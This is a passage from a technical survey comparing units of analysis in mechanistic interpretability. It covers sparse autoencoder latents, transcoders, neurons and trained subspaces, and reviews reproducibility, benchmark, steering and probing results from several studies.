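Swapping a value between runs settles the matter here. If we take $h_1 = 2$ from the run with both inputs on and put it into the run with both off, the output becomes 2, which counts as on. That is correct if $h_1$ means "at least one input is on", because nothing in the network then indicates that both are on. If $h_1$ contained the answer, the output should have stayed off, because the answer is 0 in both runs.

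Swapping activations does not always identify a single correct set of units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, small enough to list every candidate explanation. Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single subnetwork could fit several assignments of logic gates to neurons. The researchers also tested two different algorithms for XOR by swapping activations, and each passed every swap at several places in the network.

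An explanation of XOR has to fit only four inputs, so it has few chances to fail. A language model has far more inputs, but also far more subnetworks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives some evidence from larger models. It tests every pair of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same architecture, which differ from one another only in random seed. The task was to work out which name should receive the drink. In each of the five models, exactly one pair of heads was enough to carry the task's variable. No pair was enough in GPT-2 small, which needed three heads.

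For a fixed kind of unit and standard for success, each of those five models had a unique smallest circuit. But circuit size can vary between networks that do a task equally well. Among 30 small recurrent networks that all tracked the parity of a binary sequence perfectly, ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. So if canonical circuits exist, they are specific to a particular trained network, not to the task.

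### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that dictionaries can vary in all these ways even if one true set of features lies behind them. Their postulate is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. There are $M$ directions $a_1, \dots, a_M$, and each activation is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

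where the strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that no combination of $2K$ or fewer nearly cancels out. Formally, $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where the columns of $A$ are the directions and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number. Two different lists of $K$ strengths then never give the same activation, because their difference has at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

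Peng and colleagues proved that these features form the only efficient dictionary, provided that every combination of $K$ features occurs and that the strengths vary enough within each combination. Any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly needs at least $K$ active latents. If it matches the original in both $M$ and $K$, it is the same dictionary with its latents in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

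The coloured shapes show why the strengths have to vary. If blue and square always have strength 1, a single latent can reproduce every blue square. But if their strengths vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, which no finite set of single latents can cover, so the nine-latent dictionary no longer works with one latent active.

The requirement that every combination of features occurs is harder to accept. Some features exclude each other, since a shape can't be both wholly blue and wholly red, and a text's date can't be both a Monday and a Tuesday. Also, 131,072 features with 128 active at a time give about $10^{439}$ combinations, far more than any dataset could contain. The theorem is best understood as a result about an idealised network, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that atomic features exist.

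Their *recovery principle* needs less. It concerns a dictionary with only $m$ latents, fewer than $M$, that approximates the activations on a particular dataset about as well as any dictionary of that size could. Any feature must sometimes occur without any given other feature, the active strengths must vary over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the dictionary must use the true $K$. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all but the $m$ most common features. The dictionary is then certain to contain a close match for every feature with

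$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more features, starting with the most common.

Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. With a tiny vocabulary, it might be useful to invent the word "sidewalktree". But describing a tree on its own would then take a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and the invented word would save nothing. Ordinary words such as "tree" apply in more situations, so even a limited vocabulary tends to include them.

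The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to appear grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so a dictionary 100 times larger guarantees ten times as many. In simulations with known features, SAEs recovered far more features than the guaranteed number.

The principle also applies to hierarchical features. Suppose "pet" is active on every text about a cat or a dog. If a dictionary has one latent for these features, its best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of "cat" and "dog". If it has two, they are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent is active on all pets. If it has three, it can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions *molecules*, and on their account feature splitting is a middle stage that ends when the dictionary is large enough. But separate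 latents for "pet" and "cat" must both be active on a text about a cat, so a strict limit on active latents can keep the dictionary at the middle stage.

### Three predictions and their tests

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should recur in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different text should share latents for features common in both, and very large dictionaries should recover both parents and children.

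They tested these on two *embedding models*, from Google and Nvidia, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million vectors. The number of active latents increased with SAE size, from 32 to 128. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs.

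Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of latents matched. To check whether similarity between the datasets alone explained this, the researchers made the same comparison using principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%.

To test the third prediction, the researchers looked for latents that identified the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological groups of species. At every level of these hierarchies, they found the best matches in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. A latent for words starting with "a" became less reliable as the dictionary grew and then improved again, as the molecule account predicts. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs keep 128 latents active, the dip disappeared. This suggests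 that the limit on active latents was the main cause of the splitting.

### How far the results conflict

The table gives further results for the Google model. The first two columns of percentages are for SAEs with 32 active latents, or 64 for the largest size shown.

| Latents in the SAE | Recur with another seed | Recur in every larger SAE | Recur in every larger SAE if the source has 128 active |
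|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. At 32,768 latents, Peng and colleagues found 54.5% agreement between seeds, and Paulo and Belrose found 42% with a stricter rule that also compared encoder directions. In both studies, larger dictionaries had lower agreement. But the number of latents that recur in every larger SAE rises with SAE size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881, though the share falls at the last step. A growing core of common features with a less reproducible tail would produce both sets of results. However, the comparison across sizes is uneven, because a latent in the smallest SAE has to recur in eight larger SAEs, while a latent in the 32,768-latent SAE has to recur in only two.

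Matching at a cosine of 0.7 is weak evidence that a latent is atomic. The direction for "blue square", $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$, has a cosine of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". Each of the six latents in the smaller dictionary can therefore be matched to a different one of the nine combinations in the larger dictionary. By this measure all six recur, although the larger dictionary has no latent for a colour or shape alone.

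Comparing when latents are active is a better test. If all nine coloured shapes are equally common, "blue" is active on a third and "blue square" on a ninth, and their correlation is only 0.5. Peng and colleagues also ran this kind of test with a threshold of 0.7, and 60% to 66% of the latents in the 4,096 SAEs still recurred, so combinations like these can't explain most of the matches.

Writing some latents as combinations of others also doesn't show which are basic, because this works in both directions. Leask and colleagues rebuilt latents of a large SAE from parts that resembled the latents of a small one. Peng and colleagues started with a latent from an SAE with 4,096 latents. It responded to the word "transform", the *Transformers* films and electrical transformers, and they rebuilt its direction closely from 17 latents of their largest SAE. Their stronger evidence is that a question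 about the films' robots activated the large SAE's latent for the films but not its latent for the word "transform".

Differences in sparsity probably explain part of the disagreement. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs kept between 35 and 44 latents active at every size, so the larger ones had little extra room to represent parents and children together. They also used a sparsity penalty instead of a fixed limit on active latents. For example, if a blue square has blue at strength 2 and square at strength 1, separate latents incur a penalty of $3\lambda$. A "blue square" latent of value √2 and a "blue" latent of value 1 give the same activation with a penalty of $2.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours combinations even when strengths vary, whereas a limit of two active latents allows both descriptions equally. Peng and colleagues suspect the same problem in Anthropic's largest dictionary,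 where latents for San Francisco landmarks point in similar directions.

Activating more latents is only a partial remedy, because it also makes dictionaries less reproducible. The recurrence of latents from the 4,096 SAE fell from 72.6% to 58.7% when 128 were active, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect between seeds. In their study, the SAEs trained with a penalty agreed best, but a penalty also pushes training more strongly toward combinations. Researchers could therefore get the same latents every time without those latents being atomic.

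The choice of model may matter as much. An embedding model summarises a whole text, so its features may be mostly topics, such as food or jazz. The residual stream of a generative model also has to carry grammar, position and intermediate results for later layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Until someone does, their results are good evidence for a stable core of features in embeddings, but only suggest one in the models where Leask and colleagues found combinations.

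In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use "atomic" differently, to mean a unit that an explanation does not divide further, so what counts as atomic depends on the level of detail the researcher wants. They set five criteria for a dictionary: one latent per concept, one concept per latent, every concept covered, no unused latents, and few latents active at once. With too few latents, a dictionary must omit concepts or combine them. With too many, it has duplicates or latents that are never active. These criteria can identify a good dictionary for a given list of concepts, but they can't show that those are the concepts the network itself uses.

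Zhang and Wang also evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents that contributed most to total activation were less interpretable and more often near-duplicates. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active latents supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. This weakens the case for treating recurrence as a sign of quality, because common latents are the most likely to recur. Paulo and Belrose found that shared latents were easier to describe on average, but an average over thousands of latents gives little weight to the few that dominate activation. Latents can also recur for uninteresting reasons, as when a transcoder copies the model's neurons.

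### An experiment that could decide

The two accounts differ most clearly on what should happen to a latent such as "Einstein" when a dictionary grows and can keep more latents active. If Peng and colleagues are right, a general latent for scientists should become active on texts about Einstein, and the Einstein direction should lose most of its overlap with that latent. If sparse dictionaries always contain combinations, the overlap should remain or new combinations should replace the old ones.

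To find out, researchers could train TopK dictionaries on the GPT-2 layer that Leask and colleagues used, varying the size, the number of active latents, the seed and the training text, and then train a meta-SAE on each. If the latents become atomic and point in unrelated directions, the meta-SAE will have little structure to capture, and the share of variance it explains should fall from 55% towards the share it explains for random directions. Peng and colleagues have a preliminary result of this kind for embeddings. Among latents for word beginnings such as "ab" and "ap", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But they also doubled the number of active latents, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

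The researchers would need to decide in advance how to choose $K$, the number of active latents. Nobody knows its true value, and without a rule for choosing it, a defender of the theory could blame any failure on the wrong value. If the combinations disappeared at a value of $K$ where different seeds and datasets also gave the same latents, that layer would probably have a canonical dictionary. If they disappeared only at values where different seeds gave different latents, researchers would have to choose between atomic latents and reproducible ones.

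Even a canonical dictionary of activations might not list the variables the model uses, because different circuits may read different sets of features, as in Bushnaq's example of animals and their attributes. Researchers would therefore also have to change one latent at a time and check that later layers respond to it rather than to an overlapping direction.

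## Which units best account for behaviour?

Some units may account for a model's behaviour better than others, even if no single set is correct. Researchers test this by comparing several kinds of unit on the same task, and so far the best kind has depended on the task. A subspace trained for the purpose is usually best at isolating a named variable. Neurons do well at reproducing the model's predictions, while sparse dictionaries are better at picking out narrow concepts such as particular phrases. Partly random dictionaries also score highly on several of the usual tests, so a good score is weaker evidence than it seems.

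### One benchmark for several kinds of unit

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods that researchers had previously tested on different tasks with different measures. Its tasks are finding the right name, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It has two tracks, one on circuits and one on variables.

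In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs. The researchers keep the top 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to all of them. They set the remaining connections to their values on a paired prompt, usually one with a different answer. They measure faithfulness at each size, and the score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. On arithmetic in Llama, the best ranking of connections scored 0.00, the best ranking of whole heads and MLPs scored 0.18, and a random ranking scored 0.75.

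Connections therefore look like better parts for a circuit than whole components, but the scoring rule explains some of the gap, because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections. If only two of a head's 100 outgoing connections matter, keeping the head adds 100 connections to the circuit's size, while keeping only the ones that matter adds two. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time, so even good methods misrank many connections.

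The variable track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in addition. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but give the chosen units their values from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If those units hold the carry and nothing else, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted answer, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The "answer position" is where the correct option appears in a science question.

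| Units swapped | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried one, Gemma 2 2B | Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by distributed alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

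Distributed alignment search performed best in three of the four comparisons. It has an advantage because it can build new directions for the variable, while the other methods can only select from a fixed list. All the methods used labelled examples of the variable, so these results show that a good subspace exists, but not that anyone could find it without the right hypothesis.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons, but they use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation. The coordinates in the table belong to the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary. They can still score well because the method can select any number of them, and a large set can contain most of a subspace that no single coordinate matches. The result therefore counts against these SAE latents, but it doesn't show that single coordinates are meaningful, and it doesn't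 apply to MLP neurons.

The low scores for the carried one may have little to do with the choice of unit. Llama answers 96% of the additions correctly, yet even the best swaps succeeded only 65% of the time. The model may add without carrying, in which case no unit would represent the carried one. Arora and colleagues had found neurons in the chat version of the same model that track the last digit of the sum, which suggests a different method.

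*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that transform the activations with nonlinear functions substantially improved scores. These methods might succeed because some variables lie along curves. But a powerful transformation can also do part of the computation itself, just as a powerful probe can memorise its labels, so the higher scores don't establish which unit the model uses.

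### Trained latents against random ones

SAE latents might do badly on variables because dictionaries miss the model's real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time to match the data.

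When all features were equally common, three of the four SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, limits active latents over a whole batch instead of for each activation. It matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth SAE, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. The researchers think TopK's strict limit on active latents left less room for alternative solutions.

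They then varied how common the features were, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. The SAEs found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, as the theory of Peng and colleagues predicts.

This is a hard test because the features interfere heavily with one another. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45. The same formula gives 0.26 for an SAE with 160 active latents in Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. But the artificial features were independent of one another, which should make them easier to find than real ones. The experiment at least shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

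Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so for Gemma the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training they had restricted. In one version they fixed the decoder at random directions. In another they fixed the encoder, so that each latent measured the activation along a random direction and training could adjust only its threshold and its output. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could change each decoder direction but had to keep its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

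The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents. The probe score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to recognise a concept, and guessing scores 0.5. For the editing score, the researchers replaced some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

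| SAE | Variance explained | Probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the handicapped SAEs match the trained ones. They pick the best handicapped version separately for each measure, and no single version matches the trained SAE on all of them. Across several models and layers, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Still, the gaps are small for tests meant to show whether an SAE has learned the model's features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance.

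The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Each latent's direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, can also learn freely, so it isn't surprising that soft-frozen latents were nearly as easy to describe as trained ones, scoring 0.88 versus 0.90. The version with a random encoder is the better test of descriptions, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

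The editing score is the average of success at changing one fact and success at preserving others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the handicapped ones between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test can hardly distinguish good units from bad ones at that layer. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that narrower conclusion.

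### Dictionaries that relearn the neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a stronger baseline, the MLP's own neurons. They studied 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents were near-copies of single neurons.

To find the copies, they first had to give each neuron an input direction. In these models a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, $g = w_g \cdot x$ and $u = w_u \cdot x$, after passing $g$ through a nonlinear function. When $g$ is large and positive, that function barely changes it, so the neuron's value is roughly $gu$, and its gradient is

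$$\nabla_x (gu) = u\,w_g + g\,w_u$$

The gradient points along $w_u + w_g$ when $u$ is about equal to $g$, and along $w_u - w_g$ when $u$ is about equal to $-g$. A strongly active neuron thus behaves like one of two units, depending on its sign, each with its own input direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a latent as a copy of a unit if its encoder had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with the unit's input direction and its decoder had a cosine above the same threshold with the unit's output direction.

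In most of the models, copies accounted for over half of all latent activations two-thirds of the way through, and in Gemma 3 27B they accounted for 83%. Their share depends on the threshold. With the stricter threshold of 0.7, and averaging over the second half of each model, copies accounted for more than half of activations in only seven of the 13 transcoders. A copy is active more than ten times as often as other latents, so copies made up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of the activations.

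If a dictionary mostly relearns the neurons, training it may add little. Shabalin and Piotrowski go further and report that retraining a transcoder with a different random seed reproduces only the features that copy neurons, but their own counts for one layer of Gemma 3 4B do not support this.

| Latents in the transcoder | Recur in another run | Recur and copy a neuron | Share of recurring latents that are copies |
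|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

In the TopK transcoders, about a fifth of the recurring latents in the smallest dictionary are not copies, and in the largest dictionary most of them are not copies. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents had 67,000 that recurred and 13,000 copies, so at least 54,000 of the recurring latents were not copies. The researchers acknowledge this group but do not explain it.

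The counts do support a weaker claim, that copies are far more likely than other latents to recur. In the smallest dictionary, 94% of copies recurred, compared with about 9% of other latents. In the largest, the figures were 91% and 1%. The training method may explain part of the difference, because many of the other latents in the TopK transcoders had stayed close to their random starting directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents that were ever active had moved far from their starting directions. The results of seed studies of SAEs may partly reflect the same problem.

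### Predicting the output or rebuilding the activation

Neurons and transcoders can both replace an MLP with a small number of active units, so they can be compared directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, typically between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. On its own, this worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the remaining neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a constant average would have.

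The researchers then trained one linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, but the neurons still reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders did. The same pattern appeared in other models. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the next token, but it still improves the transcoder's score when units are ranked by reconstruction error.

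The comparison is somewhat unfair to transcoders. The correction was trained using the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to match one layer's output. In the earlier comparison with weight pieces, transcoders improved greatly once they were trained on the final output. A fair test would give both kinds of unit the same correction and training objective.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the *Jacobians* of the MLP and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The copies alone gave almost the same figure, while all the other latents together gave about 0.05. This is good evidence that the copies reflect how the layer responds to small changes. It doesn't cover large changes, such as removing a latent, which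 the researchers did not test in general.

Shabalin and Piotrowski removed latents in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a transcoder for that layer, they found 87 latents that write to the same subspace as those neurons. Of these, 63 closely matched a neuron's output direction and the other 24 did not.

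| Latents removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 that match no neuron | No noticeable change |
| The 63 that match a neuron | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The researchers conclude that the 24 are artefacts of training. But removing the 24 after the 63 lowers performance by another 45 percentage points. The two groups apparently compensate for each other's loss, like the copying heads in the earlier example, so testing the 24 alone is not enough.

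At the usual 10 to 100 active units per token, attribution graphs built from one set of dictionaries, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, traced more of the answer to identified units than graphs built from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders did not have this advantage, so the result depends on the particular transcoder as well as the kind of unit. Arora and colleagues had found neurons about as good as SAE latents for small circuits, but they used a different measure, faithfulness on sentence templates.

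### Finding a concept with one unit

Someone monitoring a model may care less about reproducing its predictions than about finding a unit for a given concept. *Sparse probing* tests for such a unit by choosing the one or few units whose activity best separates examples with the concept from those without it. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 such tasks, on subjects including sentiment, programming languages and factual recall. They scored each unit by the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

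Neurons scored higher on average than latents in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single neuron scored 0.883 and the best transcoder latent 0.843. The neuron was clearly better on 79 tasks, the latent on 15, and the rest were ties. With 16 units per task the gap was smaller, with neurons at 0.925 and latents at 0.911. Ordinary linear probes also compete strongly with both, since they can use every coordinate of an activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite earlier work in which SAEs did not beat such probes on these tasks.

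Transcoder latents outperformed neurons when the concept was a specific pair of words. The researchers collected 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and tested whether a unit could distinguish passages containing the phrase from passages containing only one of its words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron scored 0.891 on average and the best latent scored 0.988.

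The gap between latents and neurons was much larger in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. The latent's strongest example contained the phrase for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with 0.0% for neurons. A neuron can thus separate the test passages quite well while responding most strongly to something else, so a high probing score does not show that a unit represents the concept. Korznikov's results with random SAEs support the same conclusion in a different way.

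The transcoder's advantage also depended on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest example contained the phrase for 21.7% of latents in a transcoder trained to work at several dictionary sizes at once, compared with 2.6% of latents in a plain TopK transcoder and 0.6% of neurons.

In one case study, a dictionary had units that appeared more specific to the word "red" than individual neurons were. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red", and three neurons in one layer responded. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest examples contained only "red". One latent's output direction had a cosine of 0.73 with its closest neuron but 0.85 with a combination of four neurons. This is only one example, but we would expect this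 result if the model represents "red" with a few neurons at once and the dictionary turns that combination into a single unit.

### Steering with units that are easy to describe

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that a unit with a clear description will also be good for steering. It used 90 SAEs for three models of 2 to 9 billion weights. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, and each had about 16,000 latents.

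To steer with latent $f$, they replaced the activation $x$ with

$$x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f$$

where $v_f$ is the latent's decoder direction, $m_f$ sets the scale, for example the latent's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the intervention. A language model then rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a latent can't compensate for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. For interpretability, another language model described each latent from examples and tried to predict which new passages would activate it.

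The quality of an SAE's descriptions was only weakly related to how well it steered. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30, which means that the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents ($\tau$ = 0.54). It was slightly negative in SAEs with more than 500 active latents, but chance could explain this.

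Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 53% on average over the best previous selection method. When they compared SAEs after this selection, interpretability no longer predicted steering scores.

One likely reason is that the two scores measure different halves of a latent. A latent's description is based on the inputs that activate it, which depend on its encoder, while steering uses its decoder direction. The encoder can be accurate even if later layers hardly use what the decoder writes. A researcher who wants to steer a model should therefore choose units by their effect on the output rather than by their descriptions.

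These results compare SAEs with one another, so they cannot show whether SAE latents steer better than other units. Korznikov and colleagues cite a finding from AxBench, the benchmark that supplied the steering score, that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

Neurons can also be used for steering. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles, repeatedly told it that its answers were wrong, and had another model rate its replies for frustration. They then reversed and amplified the output of 41 neurons. The share of conversations rated at least 5 out of 10 fell from 66% to 31%, and scores on two standard question-answering tests did not change. They did not try latents on the same task. They found the neurons by computing a difference-of-means direction for frustrated replies and tracing which neurons responded to it, so they relied largely on the direction to locate the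 behaviour.

### How layer and model size change the ranking

The case for neurons is stronger in later layers. For every transcoder tested, copies of neurons made up at least about 38% of the latents in attribution graphs in the last third of the models, compared with at most 33% in the first third. The transcoders' clear advantage on word pairs came from the first six layers, where models combine neighbouring tokens into phrases. A ranking of units from one layer may therefore not hold in another.

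The effect of model size is less clear. The next table gives the average share of copies in the second half of four Gemma 3 models, using the 0.7 threshold. All four transcoders have about 262,000 latents per layer.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Copies as a share of the dictionary | Copies as a share of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 3.6% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 7.2% | 53% |
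| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 17.7% | 55% |

Copies of neurons take up nearly five times as much of the dictionary in the largest model as in the smallest. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise to larger models having more neurons to copy while the dictionary stays the same size. The number of neurons roughly triples, which accounts for much of the rise. The copies' share of activity, which matters more for explaining behaviour, has no steady trend. Four models from one family are too few to predict what happens in much larger ones.

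Many of the largest models are also mixtures of experts, which have far more neurons in each layer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.2 million per layer, or 2.4 million units if positive and negative values count separately. A transcoder with 262,000 latents could not copy even a quarter of these neurons. But each token uses only 21,504 of the neurons in a layer, the same number as a layer of Gemma 3 27B contains.

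When a model has so many neurons, each may be able to specialise more. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture of experts, the best neuron's strongest example contained the right phrase for 20.1% of the word pairs, compared with 0.0% in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a transcoder on one layer of a Qwen model. That layer has 131,584 neurons, and the transcoder had copies of only about a quarter of them. They advise against using transcoders on mixtures of experts, but these experiments are preliminary and cover one layer or one kind of concept.

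None of these studies compares the main candidates in a model as large as those that leading companies deploy. The largest dense model in them has 27 billion weights, about one-sixtieth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Researchers have compared whole-model parameter decomposition with transcoders only in a model with 67 million weights. The most useful missing comparison would test neurons, dictionary latents, trained subspaces and weight pieces on the same behaviours in one large open-weight mixture-of-experts model. Each method would get the same number of active units and the same training objective, with partly random units as a control. The comparison would also need tasks less well-defined than choosing a verb or adding two numbers, because a unit that accounts well for behaviour on those tasks may not do so on the long, open-ended work for which people use the largest models.

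## Proposed rules for choosing a unit

The best unit in these comparisons depended on the task, so a researcher with a new question needs a rule for choosing one. Some researchers match the unit to the goal of the study. Others choose units that behave like the variables of a stated algorithm, units that give the shortest description, or whatever works. Sceptics doubt that anyone should start from small parts. These rules can lead to different units for the same question.

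### Matching the unit to the goal

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a unit as a *mediator*, a cause that lies between a model's input and its output. To measure how much a unit $z$ matters, a researcher runs the model on an input $x$, where the unit has its natural value $z_1$, and then runs it again with the unit forced to another value $z_2$. The change in some measure $m$ of the output is the unit's *indirect effect*:

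$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

If the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a researcher sets an attention head's output to its average, the head's indirect effect is 0.6. The same formula applies equally to a layer, a neuron or a direction, so researchers cannot use it to choose between them. Mueller and colleagues therefore compare kinds of unit by how finely they divide the network, how easy they are to search, and how easy they are to interpret.

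| Unit | Candidates in GPT-2 small | How to search them | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 12 | Test each one | Each has many roles |
| Attention head | 144 | Test each one | Nearly all have several functions |
| Neuron | 36,864 | Test each one, or estimate effects from gradients | Many have several meanings |
| Dictionary latent | As many as the researcher trains | Train a dictionary, then test each latent | Reconstruction error, and labels that need checking |
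| Direction or subspace | Infinitely many | Optimise, using labelled examples | The researcher must already have a hypothesis |

Someone who only wants to know where something happens, perhaps to edit it, can test layers, heads or neurons one by one. Someone with a clear idea of how the model does a task can train a subspace to check it. Mueller and colleagues recommend starting with fine-grained learned units, such as dictionary latents, to explain a behaviour when there is no strong hypothesis and plenty of computing power. This advice predates the finding by Arora and colleagues that neurons can do about as well in small circuits, so neurons now look like a reasonable starting point too. Mueller and colleagues do not rank weight pieces. By their criteria, weight pieces are fine-grained and often readable, but finding them takes a lot of computation.

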